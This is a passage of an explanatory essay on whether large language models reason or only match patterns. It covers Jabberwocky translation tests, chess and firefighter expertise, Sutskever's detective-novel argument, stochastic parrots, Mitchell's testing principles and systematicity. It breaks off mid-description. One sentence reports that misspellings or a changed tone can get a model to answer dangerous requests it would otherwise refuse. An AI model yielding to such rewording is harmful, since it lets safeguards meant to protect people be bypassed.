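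Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas apply the argument to language models using the nonsense texts mentioned earlier, which are named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) describes the method and reports a larger set of results. A program separates each content word into a stem and an ending, replaces the stem with a random nonsense word chosen to look unlike real English, and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". The program keeps words such as "the", "if" and "must", along with capitals, punctuation and numerals. Each nonsense word stands for the same real word throughout.

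One passage explains that American federal law overrides conflicting state law. Its nonsense version begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint." A Gemini model translated this sentence correctly and recovered nearly the whole argument, but it gave cigarette labels as the example instead of medical device labels. The researchers then replaced every content word with BLANK, so that the model couldn't tell which words were repeated. Gemini 3 Pro again recovered the argument, again with cigarettes, and correctly named Massachusetts as the state that lost in court. That detail may have come partly from memory, since the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising in 2001.

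Another test used a Reddit post from the same day, too new for the model to have memorised, asking whether people in the Netherlands eat *ontbijtspek*, a breakfast bacon, raw. The model translated the nonsense version as a question about whether the seasoning MSG is safe to eat in the United States. Its translation correctly described a worried shopper who had bought something from a shelf of similar products, tasted it at home and only then read the label. When the researchers supplied the single word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about whether *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked beef, is raw meat. That one word changed how the model interpreted dozens of others.

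To measure success more broadly, Lupyan and Yang used 150 passages from fiction, screenplays and podcasts. Another model converted each original and its translation into lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They report an average of 0.59, compared with 0.43 when each translation was paired with a random passage of the same genre, so the translations captured something specific to their originals. But a translation that scores near the average can still contain large errors. One that scored 0.64 turned an old mare grazing in a pasture into a young person playing.

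The opening of *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training, scored highest, at 0.99. But familiar texts did not always score higher than new ones. A translation of an unpublished student essay scored 0.92, against 0.54 for a Wikipedia excerpt on the same subject. Across nine such pairs, the familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the new ones 0.61. This difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of memory.

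Without capitals and numerals, the average score fell to 0.48, not far above the score for random passages. This helps explain the success with the football report, which still had its numbers.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern-matching is a key ingredient of intelligence and not an alternative to it. They also argue that people work in much the same way, and cite adults who can define an even number and still call 798 odd, a finding from *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013). (The larger body of research on everyday reasoning needs separate treatment.)

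The media artist Eryk Salvaggio disagrees. In his Cybernetic Forests essay *Unreasonable Effectiveness* (2026), he suggests that the legal passage kept enough of its structure to evoke the original wording, and he sees no reason to think that translating it requires thought. The new texts are a fairly good answer to the first point. The second stands, because the demonstration shows what a model can recover but not what kind of process it uses.

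Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that they have only a vague idea of the mechanism. They don't know whether a model first identifies the topic and works down to the words or builds up from small phrases. They also found that base models cannot do the task at all and that models without training in extended reasoning do it badly. Reasoning models might be proposing readings and checking them, which would be rather different from a network settling on a reading all at once.

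The other difficulty is that people are much worse at this than models. Lupyan and Yang say that they can't make sense of such texts themselves. In an earlier experiment, adults read a 600-word children's story with nonsense words in it, and 38% then correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". None of the people who hadn't read the story chose it. So people do extract some meaning this way. Models may have learned the same patterns and use them better, or they may have learned patterns that people never do, in which case we can learn little about human thinking from the demonstration.

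In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) review 363 articles and find that people and AI systems share biases, distorted memories and an inability to show how they reached a decision. They infer that both rely on statistics and association rather than perfect logic. But two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, so shared errors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

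### Chess players and fire commanders

Studies of human experts provide more direct evidence. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three remembered only a few and the master's advantage disappeared.

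The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one item. Simon's estimates of how many groups a master knows centred on about 50,000. Later studies found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, which fits the theory because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

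To choose a move, however, strong players rely on calculation as well as memory. They recognize which moves deserve attention, then work out what would follow, sometimes many moves ahead, and find that some of those moves lose.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found a similar division of labour among fire commanders. In the mid-1980s they interviewed 26 experienced commanders about difficult incidents and examined 156 decisions. They had expected the commanders to compare options, but found signs of this in fewer than one decision in eight. Usually a commander recognised the type of situation and thought of a workable action straight away.

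In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein's explanation is that the situation didn't match any pattern the lieutenant knew.

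These are recollections, and people often misjudge how they reached a decision. Klein's account also involves more than recognition, since commanders often imagined how an action would unfold before ordering it, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. In later work together, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors of intuition, agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people can learn from feedback.

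### Mathematics and logic

The hardest objection to this view is that people do mathematics and logic. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes applies to numbers nobody has written down, and it doesn't depend on their resemblance to familiar ones. Hume held that such reasoning doesn't rest on habit.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that people have found ways to extend a pattern-matching brain, including number systems, mathematical notation, maps, diagrams and language itself. Few people can multiply 47 by 36 in their heads. On paper, a person can write 282 for 47 × 6 and 1,410 for 47 × 30, then add the two to get 1,692. Each step uses a familiar fact, and the paper keeps a record of the results. Language models benefit from writing down their carries for the same reason.

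There is good evidence that such tools matter. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no exact number words. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults matched a row of objects accurately while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. People trained on an abacus can learn to calculate without one by imagining the beads.

Even so, a person multiplying on paper follows an exact procedure and has to know which step comes next and what counts as a mistake. Recognising 7 × 6 doesn't supply that knowledge. Somebody also had to invent the notation. Lupyan himself has raised this problem. Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013) quotes him as saying that the real question is how people ever get beyond these limitations. So the claim that human thinking is nothing but similarity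 fails. This leaves the more modest claim that people become exact by adding learned procedures and external tools to a brain that is not naturally exact, which gives no reason to think that machines could not do the same.

Counting the procedure as one more pattern would save the stronger claim, but only in the broad, nearly empty sense of "pattern-matching" that no observation could count against. In a review of *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition*, Massaro made a related complaint about Margolis, who explained people's answers to a well-known logic puzzle by finding everyday situations in which each answer would make sense. Massaro wrote that the theory predicted nothing, because Margolis could do this for every possible answer. The same worry applies to the free-energy principle, which Friston himself treats as a mathematical principle, not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

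If "pattern" means only similarity, the view predicts that chess masters will remember positions less well when the pieces are placed at random, and they do. It also predicts that people will have trouble recognizing 798 as even, because two of its digits are odd. Some people do, but most get it right, presumably because they look at the last digit and apply the rule.

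## The view that predicting words can produce real reasoning

Chomsky and Lupyan both regard a language model as a pattern-matcher, and disagree mainly about whether a person is anything more. Other researchers and philosophers question this shared view of models. They argue that knowing a network learned to predict text doesn't explain how it does so, and that one good way to predict what people write is to reason about the things they are describing.

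### Simple goals and complicated minds

The usual argument, which Scott Alexander makes, is that evolution selected for reproduction and produced brains that can do algebra. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, joke that if a model is just a next-token predictor, then humans are "just next-child producers". Selection and training both act only on results, so they can favour any inner mechanism that improves them, including one that plans ahead or keeps track of what other people want.

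The example of evolution refutes the general principle that a simple goal can produce only a simple system, but it doesn't show that a particular training run will produce a system that reasons. Bacteria have been under the same selection pressure for billions of years and still can't do algebra. Hussain and colleagues also accept that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have helped reasoning evolve.

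Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off. In Astral Codex Ten, he draws a closer parallel between evolution and AI companies, which design learning systems for profit, and between next-token prediction and the brain's prediction of sensory input. On this view, a child learns addition partly because adding correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Hussain and colleagues ask whether, if predictive processing is right about the brain, anyone who thinks a simple predictive goal rules out thought must also conclude that people don't think.

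They also give a reason to expect prediction to teach more than word order. People wrote most of the training text with aims in mind, so a network that keeps track of a writer's aims can better predict the writer's words.

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known example in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, so the next word is the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting that word, its understanding of the book increases.

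Suppose there are six suspects. If a network can predict only that one of their names comes next, it gives each a probability of 1/6, and its loss on that word is ln 6 = 1.79. A network that works out who did it and gives the right name a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. A rule based on the genre helps much less. If the least suspicious character is guilty half the time, a network that always gives that character a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.50.

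So predicting some next words is as hard as solving the problems that people write about. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a physics professor who thinks silently before answering a student. The transcript contains the answer but not the thinking. Arithmetic is a clearer example, since the text after "4,817 × 9,203 =" is 44,330,851, and the answers to similar problems don't give all eight digits.

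The example doesn't prove that training will teach a network to solve mysteries. Working out the culprit lowers the loss on a single word by 1.74, which lowers the average loss per word in a 100,000-word novel by less than 0.00002. A network can gain far more by learning grammar and common phrases. The small gains add up over many books and arguments, but people have to test models to find out whether those gains amount to reasoning.

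Memory is a bigger problem, because a network that has read a review naming the murderer can predict the name almost as well as one that worked it out from the clues. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) describes a test inspired by Sutskever's example and built from out-of-copyright mystery stories. GPT-4-turbo named the culprit 83.5% of the time, but Gupta points out that the stories, and notes about them, were very likely in the training data. Accuracy fell when he swapped the characters' names, though by only about 1–3% according to a later account. That small drop could mean that the models followed the plot, or that they recognised a famous plot under new names.

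The later account, *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), reports a better test. It uses a detective board game whose cases are not online, except for a practice case excluded from the scores. A player reads about a new client of Sherlock Holmes and then visits about 15 locations, each with a short text that may contain clues. One question in the practice case is how John Bont died. He had foam around his mouth, which suggests poison, and a puncture wound in his chest. Someone had recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is too bitter to swallow without noticing, so the answer is that someone injected him with it.

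Five computer science students and a range of models from 2024 and 2025 answered 37 questions from 11 cases, revising their answers after every location. Scores ran from 0 to 3, with credit for solving a case early. The students averaged 1.43, and the best scored 1.80. GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 1.45. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3-pro scored 2.10 and 2.14. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that both would be in the top 5% of people, but because they tested only five students, they are confident only that GPT-5 would beat about 86% of people. Models did worse relative to the students on longer cases.

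These results support Sutskever on the main point, since the models combined clues in stories they had almost certainly never read. They give less support to the idea that prediction alone is enough, because the models that clearly beat the students had also been trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was ahead of the average student after reading only the introduction, so familiarity with detective fiction may also have helped. But its lead grew as more clues appeared, which familiarity doesn't easily explain.

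Sutskever was more cautious in 2023 than people who repeat his example tend to be. He told Huang that the models' reasoning was not yet as good as their other abilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their being useful. In November 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Arguments that a model is "just" something

Hussain and colleagues use Scott Aaronson's term "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss a model by calling it "just a" such-and-such. One of the two forms they discuss is "it's just a next-token predictor". People who say this seldom name the ability that the model lacks or explain why training on prediction could not produce it. The phrase is also out of date as a description of training, as earlier sections explained.

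The other form is "it's just a machine". Someone who defines thinking as a human activity can conclude that machines don't think, but the definition isn't evidence about what machines can do. In a milder version, critics want very strong evidence that a machine thinks, because people readily see thought in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a risk, but answer that people also have the opposite habit, and for a long time denied that animals had emotions or self-awareness.

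Hussain and colleagues add that "it's just memorisation" may be another form. To make that argument properly, a critic would have to show how much a model relies on memory and why relying on memory is incompatible with thinking, since people also rely on it in tasks meant to test reasoning. They don't claim to have shown that models think, and they don't object to critics who document particular failures.

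*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a good argument that training, instead of reasoning, explains a model's behaviour. The two explanations have to compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the one based on training has to be better. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google.

Predicting words and reasoning are often compatible. A model that fills the gap in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ___" is predicting a word and also doing a logic exercise. "It predicts the next token" is not an informative explanation, because it fits every possible output equally well. "It matches surface patterns" is more useful, since it implies that the model will fail when someone changes a detail that matters.

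Models have sometimes given the familiar answer to a riddle after its details were changed. In the original riddle, a boy is injured in a car crash that kills his father, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. This is evidence of a shortcut, but people take shortcuts too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, without noticing that the question should say Noah. A critic who argues that models don't reason therefore needs to show a pattern of failures and rule out more mundane causes. For instance, models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters.

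Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy can work. For example, if a model describes a feeling, its training on human descriptions of feelings plausibly fully explains what it wrote.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Murray Shanahan wrote that many tasks requiring intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and readers took him to mean that models are nothing more than predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he should have written "cast as" instead of "reduced to". The correction matters because casting a chess problem as a next-word problem, by writing "the winning move is", makes it no easier to solve. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), argue that "it only does linear algebra" doesn't show that a model lacks some mental ability. They think evidence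 about a model's inner workings has to settle many of these disputes, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews some of that evidence.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the weaker argument that models are also joke tellers and sources of advice to their users. Filling these roles doesn't show that a model reasons, since a joke book also provides jokes without reasoning.

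Keller and Eisenmann (2026) object to treating thought as all or nothing in *Understanding Large Language Models*. People differ in their mental abilities, and a model could have an ability in part or in a different form. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has raised the possibility of an "alien intelligence". Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest one such different form in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that if models think at all, they probably do it purely by association, with one idea prompting the next and no rational step between them.

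### Stochastic parrots

The best-known opposing view is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They argue that a model strings words together according to how words combined in its training data, and that readers supply the meaning they find in the result. Much of the paper covers other problems with large models, including their energy use and the prejudices in their training text.

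Bender and Alexander Koller set out the underlying argument in 2020. They distinguish the form of language (its marks and sounds) from its meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate. Those intentions are usually about things outside language. A system trained only on form has access to only one side of this relation, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

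In one thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

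This is a much better argument than "it's just a predictor", because Bender and Koller specify which ability is missing and explain why training can't supply it. Hussain and colleagues exempt it from their criticism for that reason. If the argument is right, a model trained only on text shouldn't be able to respond usefully to the plea about the bear. Bender and Koller tried the plea on GPT-2, which produced nothing useful. Current chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction, though not decisively, since their training text contains plenty of advice about bears and the messages the octopus overheard contained none.

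Sutskever replies to this kind of argument that text contains a lot of information about the world, because people write about the world. Networks trained only on text can rate red as more like orange than like blue, although they have never seen a colour. He thinks such facts get into text slowly, so a person, who hears about a billion words in a lifetime, needs eyes to learn them, while a network that reads trillions of words can learn them from text alone. Bender and Koller could answer that knowing how colour words relate to each other is different from knowing what red looks like. That seems right about red, but it is less clear what a network trained only on text would fail to understand about prime numbers or contract law.

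Their premise also fits current systems less well than those of 2020. Many models now train on images as well as text, and models with tools get information from outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, which queries genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The 2021 paper goes further and states that a language model's text isn't based on any representation of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict people, and that later training on human preferences further encourages this. Whether a model has done so is an empirical question that its training history alone can't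 settle.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls Alan Turing's 1950 remark that examiners use oral questioning to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing trusted such questioning to tell the difference. If it would eventually reveal a machine that only parrots, researchers can look for the questions that do so. If no questions would, then a machine could reach AGI and still be a parrot, and the parrot argument would have no bearing on how far away AGI is.

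### Libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Farrell, the developmental psychologist Gopnik and two colleagues, a statistician and a sociologist, call the debate about whether models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see a large model as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and compare it to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

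This could work the way a market price does. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers, millers and bakers know about harvests and demand. It can reflect more than any one of them knows, even though a price has no understanding of wheat. Similarly, a model's answer about wheat may draw on what thousands of people have written. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

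This account explains well where a model's knowledge comes from and why it can know so much without having done anything. But calling a model a technology leaves open which procedures it contains. A pocket calculator is a technology too, and it really does carry out addition. Developers also train models to act as agents that search, write code and respond to the results. Such an agent may have no motives of its own, but a library does none of these things. The comparison would be most convincing if models only ever produced knowledge that people had already put into them.

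### Where the views disagree

The claim that a training task doesn't determine how a model works predicts very little, because it is compatible with models that reason and models that don't. The last column of the table therefore gives the stronger claim that training has produced some reasoning in current models. Few of these writers take a position on all six points, so some entries go beyond what they have said. Farrell and colleagues' predictions about models would mostly resemble those of Chomsky and colleagues.

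| Point of disagreement | People explain and machines only predict | Human thinking is pattern-matching too | Prediction can produce reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and content | People can apply a rule to any subject. Models do well only on familiar subjects and wording. | People and models both reason better about familiar subjects, and make similar mistakes. | People and models both use some real rules alongside shortcuts. Better training gives models more of the rules. |
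| Scarce data | People learn from little because their minds limit the possibilities. More data will not give models this ability. | People learn quickly only when something resembles their earlier experience. The same is true of models. | People start with useful built-in preferences. Models need far more data at first, but can then learn new tasks from a few examples. |
| Causes | People can work out what would happen if something changed. Models repeat causal claims and fail on new arrangements. | People often mistake association for cause, and so do models. | People build causal models. Language models can learn to do so from text, tools and feedback. |
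| Inner mechanism | Brains contain grammars and causal models. Networks contain only associations. | Brains and networks both settle on the reading that best fits many weak clues. | Brains and networks both contain procedures and world models, which may differ in form. |
| New problems | People find new explanations. Models recombine what people have already written. | People mostly extend old patterns with the help of tools such as notation. Models can do this too, close to what they know. | People and models can both solve problems that nobody has solved, and models do best where training can check the answers. |
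| Moral judgement | People judge by reasons and principles. Models repeat acceptable opinions, which shift with the wording. | People judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Models reproduce the same intuitions and biases. | People can weigh moral reasons in unfamiliar cases. Models can learn to do so, whether or not they care about the outcome. |

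## Whether people and models reason by rules or by content

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a problem's subject changes but its logical form stays the same. These predictions are hard to check, because a good score doesn't show how someone reached the answers.

### How tests mislead

The usual warning is Clever Hans, a German horse whose story Melanie Mitchell retells in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904 Hans was famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop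 tapping when the questioner's expression changed, a cue Pfungst gave even when he tried to suppress it.

Language models can also get answers right in ways the tester did not intend. The simplest is having seen the answers in training. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A model that has never seen a question may still have seen enough similar ones to estimate the answer. Sometimes the test material contains a clue. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often with malignant lesions.

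Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Psychologists distinguish competence, meaning what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers argued that many of these babies do know, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in machines, where a base model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which rearranging multiple-choice answers could change the scores.

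*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, reports both kinds of error. The study used 480 puzzles, similar to but simpler than the ARC-AGI puzzles covered in a later section, in which the solver sees how a few coloured grids change and makes the same change to a new one. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when it received the colours as numbers, and people solved 73% from pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule. In one puzzle the answer was the middle colour in a row, but Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, although the numbers were arbitrary codes for colours. When their answers were correct, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. With pictures, o3 never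 solved more than 29%, but the models often described the right rule and then failed to apply it, sometimes because they misjudged the size of the grid.

Comparisons with people are often uneven too. People usually get instructions and practice, while models often get only the question. A critic may also treat a model's mistake as proof that it can't reason, without checking whether people make the same mistake.

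### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell calls language models a kind of "alien intelligence". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) summarises her view as being that they work through mechanisms unlike human ones. A test designed for people therefore rests on assumptions that may not hold for a model. For example, a bar exam assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. Psychologists who study babies and animals have long experience of this problem, and Mitchell recommends borrowing their methods. Mitchell published six principles in AI Magazine in 2026:

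1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other creatures and machines. A monkey that seems to be smiling is frightened.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out others.
3. Vary the problems to see whether the ability survives.
4. Ask what mechanism produces the answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

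Her example of the second principle comes from research on babies. A 2007 study found that infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet climb a hill, and avoided one that had pushed the climber down. Five years later another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that had pushed the climber down. The original team disputed this, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no reliable preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks that AI research has too few exchanges of this kind.

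One of her own studies did lead to such an exchange. She and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?" and rewrote them with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the models' original success, replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could run code to do the counting performed about as well as people. The third and fifth principles conflict here, because changing a problem tests whether an ability is general but may also add a demand unrelated to that ability.

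In the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell says that dealing with novelty takes world models and analogy, and that she doesn't think language models have that capacity yet. She also agrees that individual people are less general than they seem, and attributes much of human generality to social life. In the Yale Review, she writes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, while a model may do one task brilliantly and fail at a similar one. Testing that contrast requires data on people as well as models.

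### The argument from systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic case for rule-like human thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Similarly, anyone who can think that A is north of B can think that B is north of A. They called this systematicity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might memorise how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If people stored thoughts the way a phrase book stores sentences, some people would be able to think one of these thoughts but not the other. Since no one seems to be like that, they conclude that thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, as $R(a,b)$ and $R(b,a)$ do.

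A network without such structure could have separate units for "John as the one acting", "loves" and "Mary as the one acted on". But then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate the same units as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". More specific units would solve this, but with 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a separate unit for every simple sentence would take 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million units. A system with reusable parts needs only 1,100 words and a way to combine them.

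Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a system of symbols, as a computer does, but objected that nothing inherent in a network makes it systematic. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since someone could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) answer in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that such a program would need an extra rule to reject the second sentence, so a symbolic system is systematic by default, while a network is not.

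In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether a network can learn to behave systematically by training a small transformer on many invented languages. In one of them, "fep" might mean a coloured disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times". The network then had to work out "kiki blicket" after seeing "kiki" only on its own. They reported that it matched people. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the same network did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and made unsystematic mistakes even on familiar kinds of problem. Because the network was small and its training specialised, its failures are weak evidence about large language models.

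Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that large models combine ideas about as flexibly as people do when both are held to the same standard. They accept that a gap remains, and note that a misspelling or a change of tone can make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. But they point out that people are not perfectly systematic either. In 2017, Lake had co-written "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People", which contrasted human model-building with the pattern recognition of networks.

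The argument from systematicity is about which thoughts a person can have. It doesn't imply that people reason correctly with them, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said they weren't portraying human thought as supremely logical. They also noted that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, which suggests that people know more than their performance shows.

### Where people depend on content

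The best-known evidence that people don't simply apply logical rules comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other".

The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows a consonant on the other side. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only 5 of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right. Nearly half chose A and 4, and a third chose only A. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that even when Wason used examples to warn people not to read the rule backwards, very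 few gave a completely correct answer.

People do much better when the subject is familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because people judge whether a rule is true in the letters and numbers version but look for who might be breaking it in the drinking version. Still, someone who routinely applied "if P then Q" by its form should have found the letters and numbers easy.

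Models show the same effect. In an earlier version of the same research, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), both people and models did better on realistic card problems than on abstract ones. Both were also more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. For instance, "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds valid because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would show that cows are flowers. Content made little difference to either people or models on very simple inferences.

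Arithmetic gives a milder example. In the study mentioned earlier, some adults called 798 odd. Those who classified it correctly still took longer than they did with other even numbers, and many judged it "less even" than 400.

### The painting, the soup and the stew

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether content has the same effect on reasoning about ordinary events. They gave 433 short problems to 46 language models. In January 2025, 142 people had each answered 55 of the problems online, choosing the more likely of two options to fill a gap. One problem reads "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali", and the options are "North of" and "South of". The answer is "North of", because turning around doesn't change where Ali or the painting is. Replacing the painting with Chicago shouldn't change the answer.

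Across all the problems, people answered 71% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On compass problems, they scored 58% with nearby objects such as paintings and 64% with distant ones such as cities. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago makes people think of a map, where north is fixed, while a painting makes them think of a room. The difference in scores is modest, but many models showed it too. The model most like people was gemma-4-12b, a small Google model. It did well on the kinds of problem people found easy and badly on those they found hard, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 groups of problems. Simple statistics about which words go together didn't account for the match.

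The soup problems produced odder results. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup should get colder, but people and models often say warmer. Yet when people are told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they do well at working out that the soup was on the table. In a follow-up experiment, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew on the table.

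To find out whether these mistakes were just inattention, the researchers tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions each had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time made a second wrong answer 3.84 times as likely, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. (The methods section gives 49 people for this group and 25 models for the main study, but the article's list of models has 46 entries.)

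Consistent answers rule out carelessness as the main explanation, but they don't show that people were matching patterns. A reader may assume that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew. That assumption is less natural for a cup of coffee, which people seldom heat on a stove. Someone with a good model of kitchens and cooks might therefore give exactly these "wrong" answers. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity in the problems, but this explanation works less well for the painting, whose position doesn't depend on what Ali intends.

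They then looked inside the models, at parts called attention heads, which carry information from some words in a text to others. (The article also calls them neurons.) For each problem they wrote three versions with a different relation, such as "South of" for "North of", and three with different content, such as "mountain" for "painting". While a model worked on the original, they replaced the activity of one head with its activity on an altered version and recorded the effect:

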